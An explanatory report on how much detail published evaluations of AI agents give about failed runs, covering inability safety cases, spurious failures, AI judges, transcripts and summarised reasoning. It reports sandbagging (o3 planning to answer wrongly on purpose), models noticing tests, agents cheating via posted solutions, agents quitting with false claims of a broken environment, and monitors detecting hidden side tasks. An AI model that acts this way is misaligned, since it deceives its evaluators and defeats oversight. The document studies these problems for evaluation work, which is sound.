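# How much detail published AI evaluations give about why agents fail

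## What are these reports, and why does their detail matter?

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test whether AI systems can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a biological weapon, and publish reports on what they find. Many of these tests now concern agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. When an agent fails a test, the testers have to decide how much to publish about the failure, which can be anything from a percentage to the complete record of what the agent did.

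In an invented example, evaluators hide a secret string on a small web server and ask an agent to break in and read it. The agent finds that one component of the server is out of date and writes a script to exploit it. The script needs about four minutes to run, but the software that executes the agent's commands stops each one after sixty seconds. The agent gets a timeout error, writes that the server must already have the security fix, tries two weaker ideas and stops with most of its budget unused.

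A report might count this run only as one of the seventeen failures behind "the agent solved 3 of 20 tasks". An agent with no idea how to attack a server would have earned the same score on this task. The evaluators might add a failure label, a category that gives the reason a run failed. Either "gave up early" or "tool error" would be fair here, though the first puts the fault in the model and the second puts it in the test. They might also print an excerpt showing the timeout error followed by the agent's wrong conclusion. Or they might release the full record of the run, and anyone who read it all would find a good script a hundred steps before the end.

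### Agents, transcripts and the people who test them

The sixty-second limit in the example is part of the scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe how an agent runs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and usually calls a tool. The tool's output or error message goes back to the model, which writes again. This continues until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader (a program, another model or sometimes a person) then marks the result.

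The full record of one such run is a transcript, also called a log or a trajectory. It holds the instructions, the agent's messages, its reasoning where available, the tool calls and their results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers an early study in which the institute tested agents built on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. The study produced 6,390 runs, many with a transcript the length of a novel. That is a lot to read, which partly explains why the institute, like most evaluators, has mostly reported average pass rates.

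A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The organisations that run these evaluations include METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR is an independent nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do. Developers give it access to their models and sometimes to internal data, and it publishes under its own name. The other two are government bodies, and CAISI is part of the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* follows up an earlier account of how CAISI staff used AI tools to search transcripts for agents that had cheated on tests.

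Developers also publish a system card with each major model, reporting its tests and safety measures, and in some cases a separate risk report, which is an argued assessment of the dangers from their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows why these documents matter. Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also judged the model to be well below the level of its own researchers and engineers. Both are claims about what a model cannot do, and Anthropic said it was somewhat uncertain about the one on weapons.

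### The inability argument

The standard form for claims like these is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer could use in one. A developer might show that outside controls would stop the AI system from doing harm, that the system reliably behaves well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The simplest option is the inability argument: the system is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. Clymer and colleagues say this must hold even if someone released the model openly and removed every restriction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it must hold even if the system tries to cause the harm.

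The argument starts from a threat. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) make this argument for cyberattacks, describing a threat by its attacker, method and target. Their main example is a person with some technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They recommend that the developer start with the easiest threats, and don't require it to examine every conceivable one, because they reason that a system that can't help with a crude attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

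The developer works out which abilities the threat requires, in this example finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Evaluators can't test these on a real power grid, so they build proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the dangerous activity. For hacking, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges like the one in the invented run, where the agent passes if it retrieves a hidden string and fails otherwise. Clymer and colleagues give some simpler examples. To learn whether a system could survive and earn money by itself on the internet, evaluators might test whether it can open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs.

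A proxy task also needs a pass mark, which Goemans and colleagues would set by measuring people. Their argument holds if the AI system does not raise the data analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The evaluators therefore have to know how analysts and apprentices score on the same tasks with only a search engine to help. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals, and that a company eager to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

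Next, the system has to fail despite a serious effort to make it succeed. Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on human demonstrations of the test tasks and see whether it still can't do them. A developer can show that a model has an ability just by demonstrating it, but showing that the ability is missing is harder because a model may have abilities that no one has yet brought out.

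The last requirement is a margin of safety. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in September with a better scaffold, and the testers probably won't have found the best scaffold. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the system is far from having the dangerous ability. Evaluators can get this evidence by also testing the system on easier versions of the task and on parts of the task. If an agent can manage only a simple exercise with hints, the margin is the distance between that and an unaided attack on a real network. Goemans and colleagues create a margin by setting the pass mark low, so that a system that fails would still fall short of real danger after a moderate improvement following release.

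The argument is that the system would pass the proxy tasks if it could carry out the attack, and it does not pass them, so it cannot carry out the attack. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false if a system capable of the attack can still fail the tasks.

The inability argument also weakens as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated it weak on "scalability" because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would likely have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. This seems to have happened already with cyberattacks. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reported the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, and relied on safeguards that block their misuse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the open objections to the inability part of a recent safety case,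 including that a model might notice the test and change its behaviour, and that the human scores used for comparison were noisy. It finds a strong case for dropping that part and relying on controls instead. Anthropic's claims about weapons and research show that developers still use the argument where they think they can.

### Three ways a failed test can mislead

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, which can include better prompts, more tools, a better scaffold and fine-tuning. Too little of it is the most common cause of misleading failures. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give several reasons for making this effort. A thief or an employee might modify the model. Thousands of users will try things that the evaluators never thought of. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tests while keeping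 most of the underlying ability. Goemans and colleagues say the effort needed depends on the threat, so a test meant to rule out help for amateurs needs less than one meant to rule out help for a foreign intelligence service, which may have better training data than the evaluators do.

A failure can also be spurious, meaning that the run failed for a reason other than lack of ability. METR's guidelines separate spurious failures from "real" ones by how easily someone could fix them. A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the scaffold would remove it, and if the same fix would work on nearly any set of tasks. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and a model that refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also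 describes an intermediate group, "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on another. An example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. METR called this scheme informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures really fall into these groups. In the invented run, the sixty-second cutoff is clearly spurious, but the agent's belief that the server had been fixed is harder to classify.

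Spurious failures are common enough to change results. In the AI Security Institute's hacking study, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's own set of tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

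Kirgis and colleagues' most striking figures come from a benchmark with no danger in it, in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They read the transcripts and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, and faults in the database or the grading. They scored 13 agents by the share of tasks an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both scores equal about ten tasks, so the agents had scored almost nothing on the faulty half of the test. A reader who saw only the original score would have blamed the agents for all those failures.

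A model can also sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run that weakens that view, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get some wrong on purpose. Models have also become better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures make it harder to assume that a failing model was trying, but they aren't evidence of sandbagging, because the choice could go in any direction,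 and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of which direction or how far.

Fine-tuning can partly check whether a model is hiding an ability, because a little training on correct demonstrations should bring it out. Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers do not yet understand well when this works, and that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

### The conflict

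None of these problems is visible in a pass rate, so evaluators recommend more detail in the guidelines they have written for themselves. METR wants a written description of why the agent failed in every test run that fell short of the best score, and suggests that a third party check those descriptions against the transcripts. Goemans and colleagues propose sending independent reviewers the transcripts and a report on the elicitation. Both proposals concern what reviewers should see and leave open what should be made public.

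A reader needs to know why an agent failed to believe that the model cannot do the task. But the reason for a failure may also be repair information, meaning detail that would help a developer remove it. Under METR's definition, a failure counts as spurious because it is easy to fix, so a convincing explanation of why a failure was spurious more or less describes the fix. In the invented run, the sentence "the scaffold cut the script off after sixty seconds" would settle a sceptic's doubts, but a developer could also learn from it to raise the limit. An account of a real failure could be repair information too, since it shows where more training might help. Whether developers gain much from reading such accounts is an empirical question.

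Evaluators and developers have other reasons for withholding transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues expect objections based on privacy, trade secrets and contamination, in which test material leaks into a model's training data and makes later scores unreliable. Helping competitors is also a concern. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A developer could give the same reason for withholding a transcript, although the evidence in this case was about the pace of research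 rather than agents failing tests.

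## What can a reader check at each level of detail?

What a reader can check depends on whether a report gives a success rate, failure labels, excerpts or full transcripts. In an invented test, an agent succeeds in 6 of 60 attempts at a set of hacking exercises. The developer has said beforehand that a score below 25% would support the claim that its model can't carry out the attack. In 18 of the 54 failures the exercise was faulty, and in 12 more the agent refused to do it. In the remaining 24, the exercise worked and the agent tried, but it wasn't good enough. Readers know only as much of this as the evaluators publish.

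### Success rates

Readers who see only the rate learn that the agent scored 10%, well under the developer's 25% mark. They can also work out how much luck could have mattered. If the attempts were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 60 attempts runs from about 5% to 20%, which is still below the mark. But the interval only accounts for chance. Half of the attempts tested nothing, because the exercise was faulty or the agent refused, and the interval would be the same if every attempt had been sound. Readers can't rule out from the rate alone that all 54 failures were spurious.

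According to Kirgis and colleagues, people who rely on a score assume that it reflects the agent's ability (internal validity), that the ability would carry over to real use (external validity), and that the agent does nothing dangerous while producing its result. The researchers collected published cases in which each assumption failed.

A claim that an agent can't do something depends mostly on internal validity, and in particular on the score not being too low. A benchmark called CORE-Bench had a scoring bug much like the one in METR's HCAST tasks. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing some Python packages that the standard scaffold lacked. In many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or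 more of the failed tasks. A low score can also result from limiting how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent can use. In one study of simulated cyberattacks, performance kept climbing up to 50 million tokens, so a test that stops earlier will understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

A score can also be too high. Agents in one hacking evaluation found the secret strings in solutions that people had posted online. If three of the six successes in the invented test happened this way, the 10% score would overstate the agent's ability. How evaluators count such runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

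Even a single number depends on people's decisions about individual runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one of its figures. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. They use AI models, keyword searches and their own reading to flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. They also check that the model had enough tokens. The resulting rate deserves more trust than one from a single unexamined pass, but readers can't check the work themselves.

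Even careful evaluators find faults in their tasks later. When METR revised its set of 170 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to game or the scoring had errors. It also added 73 new tasks. Its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance, so readers can't use them to tell how much the faulty tasks alone had affected the estimates.

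### Failure labels

If the report on the invented test adds that 18 failures came from faulty exercises, 12 were refusals and 24 were real, readers can recalculate the score. The result depends on how they count the 30 spurious failures.

| Treatment of the 30 spurious failures | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Leave them out | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Assume the agent would have succeeded every time | 36 of 60 (60%) |

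The 20% figure assumes that the agent would have done as well on the spoiled attempts as it did on the sound ones. It is too high if the agent mostly refused the exercises that looked most like real crimes and those were also the hardest, and too low if the faulty exercises were mostly easy. Few readers would believe that the true rate is as high as the 60% upper limit, but without the labels that limit would be 100%.

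The labels also weaken the developer's claim. The score is still under 25% after readers leave out the spurious failures, but it now comes from only 30 attempts, and its confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The evaluators would need to repair the 18 faulty exercises and run them again. They would also have to repeat the 12 refused runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because an inability argument can't rely on the model's restrictions. A developer could still cite the refusals to support a separate claim that its safeguards work.

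Kirgis and colleagues also left out spurious failures when they removed the 25 faulty tasks from the airline benchmark, τ-Bench Airline. The average score roughly doubled. In nine of those tasks, the answer key conflicted with the written policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy didn't allow it. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

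They first identified suspect tasks from the scores alone, looking for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. A reader could do the same with a table of results by task and model. Next, they gave AI judges the full prompt, the transcript and the answer key and asked whether the grader should have marked the run as correct. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

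Labels can also distinguish agents that have the same score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them. A similar difference might matter to a developer making an inability claim, such as the difference between an agent that never finds a vulnerability and one that finds it but fails to exploit it.

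### Can readers trust the labels?

Hardly anyone can read thousands of transcripts, so evaluators increasingly have AI models assign the labels. Researchers use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two labellers agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. Labellers agree well on whether an agent succeeded. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three people labelled the same 100 transcripts with an average kappa of 0.78, and four AI judges also agreed well with the human majority. Labellers agree less on why an agent failed, and how much less depends on the cause.

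An AI judge can identify refusals accurately. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated a hacking test on which a model had done surprisingly badly. They first searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed many refusals because models refuse in many different ways. They then defined four categories, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal, and had an AI judge apply them. The judge chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 runs that a researcher had labelled by hand.

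But a judge can apply a definition correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of the cause. While checking their results, Dubois and colleagues noticed models abandoning tasks with the excuse that the task was unsolvable or the test environment had problems, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include such cases. Under the wider definition, the invented run with the sixty-second limit could count as a refusal, although the agent was willing to do the task and the scaffold had cut it off.

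Judges are much less reliable on real failures. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) had two AI judges label 360 runs. They agreed on 80% of runs for "wrong reasoning", the label closest to a real failure, but the kappa was only 0.17. Two judges who rarely use a label will agree most of the time because both leave it off. This low reliability makes inability claims harder to support, because evaluators need to show that the agent reasoned badly and didn't merely run into an obstacle.

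AI judges also have trouble telling faulty tests from sound ones. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, an AI model plays the user, and a judge assessed whether this simulated user had behaved properly. The judge agreed with a human labeller on 77 of 100 transcripts (kappa 0.142). The human had found nothing wrong in 90 of the 100, so the judge would have agreed more often by approving every one. On the airline benchmark, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged 9.

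Errors on this scale would change the result of the invented test. A judge with GPT-5's error rates would mark about 39 of the 54 failures as spurious, including 28 of the 30 spurious failures and 11 of the 24 real ones. Readers who excluded those 39 would get 6 successes in 21 attempts, or 29%, and would conclude that the developer had failed to stay under its own mark of 25%. With correct labels, the rate is 6 in 30, or 20%.

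Judges tend to do worse on less common causes, and a good average can hide this. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell an agent that failed to find stored information from one that found it but failed to use it. The judge was right about 85% of 200 failures, but only about 23 of the 39 in which the agent had the information and didn't use it. It classified the other 16 as failures to find the information. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 was asked to identify the speakers at fault in 600 conversations and named exactly the right ones in 124. It scored 50.0 on a measure that gives partial credit, while blaming every speaker would have scored 49.2. After the researchers made inconsistent names uniform, its lead grew to about four points.

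Many of these judges are a year or more old, and newer models probably label better. But Dubois and colleagues say evaluators should revalidate the whole set-up whenever they change the judging model, since a new model may apply the same definitions differently. They also report that judges sometimes describe things that are clearly not in the transcript. Requiring the judge to cite the relevant lines reduces this and gives a human specific lines to check.

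Evaluators who measure a judge's errors can correct for some of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of agents that handle customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a measured miss rate to adjust the reported figure, not just report the two side by side. In the invented test, the judge flags 92% of spurious failures and 48% of real ones. If all 54 failures were real, it would flag about 26, but it flagged 39, which is 13 more. Each failure that is spurious instead of real raises the expected number of flags by 0.44. Dividing 13 by 0.44 gives about 30 spurious failures, which matches the true number. Readers can make this correction only if the report includes the judge's error rates, and they still won't know which 30 runs to exclude.

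### Excerpts

An excerpt can show that something happened at least once. If a report prints a tool error followed by the agent's mistaken conclusion, readers know that at least one failure was spurious. If it prints a working exploit from a failed run, they know that the agent can write one, whatever its score. Excerpts are therefore much more useful for refuting a claim that an agent can't do something than for supporting it, because an agent that struggles in one run may succeed in another.

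Examples also show what the labels mean. "Refusal" could cover an agent that declines a task outright or one that makes only a minimal attempt, and a labelled example of each would show how the evaluators classified them.

Whether excerpts also show how often something happened depends on how the evaluators chose them. Suppose the report on the invented test prints excerpts from five failures and all five are real. If the evaluators drew them at random from the 54, readers could reasonably infer that real failures were common. The result would still be surprising, since only 24 of the 54 failures are real and five random draws would all be real only about 1.3% of the time. If the evaluators went looking for five good examples of real failures, they were bound to find them, and readers can learn nothing from the excerpts about the other 49. The printed text would be identical in both cases.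 Dubois and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use examples to communicate a finding but to base it on figures for all the runs.

A reader's conclusion also depends on where an excerpt begins and ends. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment, which often works better than reading everything. In the sixty-second example, the five turns on either side of the timeout would show the cause of the failure. The last five turns of the run would show only an agent trying weak ideas and giving up, and most readers would think the agent itself was at fault.

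### Full transcripts

With all 60 transcripts, readers can label the 54 failures themselves and check the six successes for cheating. They can also see how close the agent came to succeeding in the real failures. If it found the vulnerability in 20 of its 24 real failures and failed only at the last step, the safety margin is small, but the success rate and failure labels would be the same if it had never found anything. Kirgis and colleagues give a milder example from a scientific coding benchmark. Some agents got further on intermediate steps when they wrote tests for their own code, but hardly any agent solved a whole problem, so the difference didn't appear in the final scores.

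A transcript is only useful for this if it is complete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. Without all the instructions, readers can't tell whether an agent broke the rules. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision, since the error may be in the grading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related finding by Algaba and colleagues that how useful a model's reasoning was for predicting whether its answer was right depended substantially on whether the reader could see the prompt and on how capable the reader was.

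Careful readers can still disagree about complete transcripts, though perhaps less than expected. Kirgis and colleagues finished examining the airline benchmark before learning that a team at Amazon had already done so. The Amazon team flagged 24 of the 50 tasks and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, with 20 in common. They disagreed on nine tasks, but both groups concluded that about half the benchmark was faulty.

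Even with transcripts, readers can't check everything. A transcript can show that a broken tool stopped the agent, but the only way to find out whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded is to fix the tool and rerun the test. Readers can see which scaffold the evaluators used, but not whether a better one exists. If evaluators publish 60 transcripts, readers also can't tell whether the evaluators ran 60 attempts or ran 90 and left some out.

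Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to analyse transcripts, and they answer three objections. One objection is that evaluators should simply build better tests. They agree in principle, but reply that agents solve long tasks in ways nobody foresees, so designers can't close every loophole in advance. The airline benchmark supports their reply, because its faults were ordinary and still affected half the tasks.

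Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still succeeded. The reply is that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeds because of a quirk of the test may fail if the set-up changes slightly. The objection has some force for dangerous capabilities, because a real attacker would willingly use a shortcut. But it doesn't extend to failures, since a failure caused by a missing software package predicts very little about what an attacker who has the package could do.

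The most practical objection is that using AI judges to read long transcripts is expensive and recreates the original problem one level up. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and a competent judge. They add that reading existing transcripts closely costs less than running more tests and teaches evaluators more. The evidence on labelling supports them for narrow questions, such as whether the agent refused. It supports them much less for broad ones, such as whether the agent or the test was at fault, where their own judges wrongly flagged between a third and a half of the sound tasks. Their case study holds up because people checked every task, which is feasible for 50 tasks but much harder for thousands of runs.

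Evaluators could follow all of these recommendations for using transcripts without publishing any. Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release transcripts, with restricted access where necessary.

### The agent's reasoning

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest cause of failure to confirm or rule out from a transcript, because an agent that deliberately uses the wrong exploit may enter exactly the same commands as one that doesn't know the right one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that evaluators would underestimate the harm a sandbagging model could do, and that its developer might release it with too few safeguards. The paper studied models that held back unless they received a password, so entering the password showed what they could really do and proved that they had been underperforming. Evaluators of an ordinary model have no password,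 but they may be able to read its reasoning.

Sometimes a model's reasoning reveals its intent, as it did in o3's run on the physics questions. In another run that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. A reader who saw only the answer could not have told that run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that misbehave often state their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI found that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read its reasoning.

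A mention of holding back is stronger evidence of sandbagging than its absence is of an honest attempt, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always mentioned the clue. Faking incompetence over a hundred steps of a hacking task probably takes some planning, so it should be more likely to show up in the reasoning than deliberately giving a wrong answer to an easy question. But in a later study of AI monitors, METR (2026) warned that sandbagging "isn't necessarily derivable from the transcript", because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning.

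Developers often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, usually written by another model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a summary may drop hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though its experiments didn't test this. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries with the hidden reasoning of Claude models and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long and sometimes wrong. One turned a hedged recollection into a definite value. The lost passages could be the important ones for someone looking for sandbagging. For example, a summary might leave out that the model wrote "I could use the other exploit, but" and then changed course.

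METR's study of monitors gives a rough measure of the difference between raw and summarized reasoning. AI monitors tried to catch agents doing a hidden side task, and seeing GPT-5's raw reasoning raised their success rate from 52% to 80%. METR had only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, and seeing those raised the rate from 72% to 78%. The summaries may explain the smaller gain, but METR notes that the monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room to improve.

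A summary may also reassure people without helping them. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems along with an AI model's answers. Those who also saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the model more than those who saw only the answers, but did no better on the problems. The participants weren't expert evaluators looking for signs of sandbagging, who might get more out of a summary.

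Outside evaluators don't always get the raw reasoning either. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI did give METR raw reasoning for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

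## What do independent evaluators publish about failures?

METR has reported on frontier models since 2023, so its reports show how one evaluator's practice has changed as agents improved. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR wrote those with no company involved. One of the older reports, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, has an unusually full count of failures by cause.

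### GPT-4o's failed runs

In August 2024, METR published details of a preliminary evaluation in which it ran GPT-4o with a simple scaffold ten times on each of 77 tasks. Some tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, took people a minute or two, and one took about 23 hours. METR had made the tasks easier than real cybercrime or AI research to track how abilities grow over time. The agent did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, though the error bars on that comparison were large.

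METR expected a more advanced agent built on the same model to do better, and it used the failures to estimate how much better. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR sorted these mistakes using the scheme in its guidelines. It judged 78 (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) tradeoffs, where a fix for one task might hurt performance on another.

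Unlike the faulty exercises in the invented test, most of these spurious failures were the agent's own mistakes. When METR called a failure spurious, it was predicting that a fix would work.

METR tested a fix for one kind of failure on ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled several possible next actions and continued with the first one that didn't make the same mistake. They repeated this whenever the agent made another such jump. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating the same action until its budget ran out.

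A person made the corrections, but METR also tested whether a model could spot the mistake. It showed 20 examples of these jumps to GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, which recognised all of them. That makes the prediction more believable, since a scaffold could include a similar check. But four out of ten is a very rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 69%, and METR had picked a type of mistake that it expected to be easy to fix. The result doesn't show how many of the 78 spurious failures would have become successes.

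METR also gave each mistake one of 17 more specific labels. The most common was bad reasoning (43 runs), followed by a flawed plan (25), submitting an answer too early (18), bad code (15) and misreading the result of an earlier action (12). METR published these counts separately from its counts of spurious and real mistakes, so readers can't tell how many of the 43 reasoning errors it considered real. That number would be one of the more useful ones in the report for assessing a claim that an agent can't do a task.

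The report also includes long excerpts, some with pages of code. In one, the agent has to find the word that produces a given hash, a scrambled version of the word that can't be directly unscrambled. It writes a program to try every combination of up to five letters, runs it once and submits "fence", which METR describes as a random answer. In another, the agent fills a command with so many blank spaces that the run breaks down. METR calls this failure spurious and says adding error handling to the agent's tools would fix it. The report includes excerpts from successes too, such as one where the agent takes apart a program and recovers the password hidden in it.

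The next month, METR reported on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after a short period of access. Small changes to the scaffold had improved the agent's performance a lot, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR said it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

### Transcripts that readers can open

METR went further in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced its time horizon measure. Kwa, West and colleagues had contractors read every run by every model in five groups of tasks to look for reasons why newer models did better. The researchers also labelled 63 failed runs by hand, about half from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and half from o1.

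| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions is too large to be chance, and Kwa and colleagues cite it as evidence that models had got better at adapting to their mistakes. It also suggests that the loops that ruined half of the unsuccessful repairs to GPT-4o's runs were a temporary weakness. The increase in abandoned tasks is less certain, because the samples are small and o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

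Kwa and colleagues didn't sort these failures into real and spurious. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early, and an agent that gives up may have been able to finish. Some of those 16 runs might have succeeded if a scaffold had made the agent check its answer before submitting, but the table doesn't show how many. The labels also differ from those in the GPT-4o report, so it's hard to track a kind of failure across the two reports.

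The paper's appendix links to complete transcripts of some runs. In one task, the agent has to use a table of buildings to find the tallest in the world in 1972. GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed in 1972, while o1-preview included everything built up to then. The paper links to both runs, so readers can judge whether GPT-4o reasoned badly or the question was unclear, though Kwa and colleagues think common sense is enough to decide.

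A link to one run is less useful for checking a claim about many runs. In a hacking exercise, agents had to open a file without knowing its text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent use the standard command that identifies a file's type. The linked transcript shows only one agent guessing, so readers would need all the runs of that task to check that no agent used the command.

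Readers can't get transcripts for most tasks, because METR has made only a small subset of its tasks public. Kwa and colleagues explain that they withhold the rest so that AI systems aren't trained on them, by accident or on purpose. A transcript includes the instructions and often much of the solution, so releasing it gives away the task. The linked transcripts come from tasks that were already public. Readers can therefore examine failures only on tasks METR chose to release, which may not be typical.

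METR releases the scores more widely. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows how often each model succeeded at each task and offers the raw data and analysis code for download, so readers can redo the statistics and look for patterns that aren't visible in a single time horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are better evidence of inability than the mixed ones, which it completed at least once, though some of the tasks it always failed may have been broken.

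### From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

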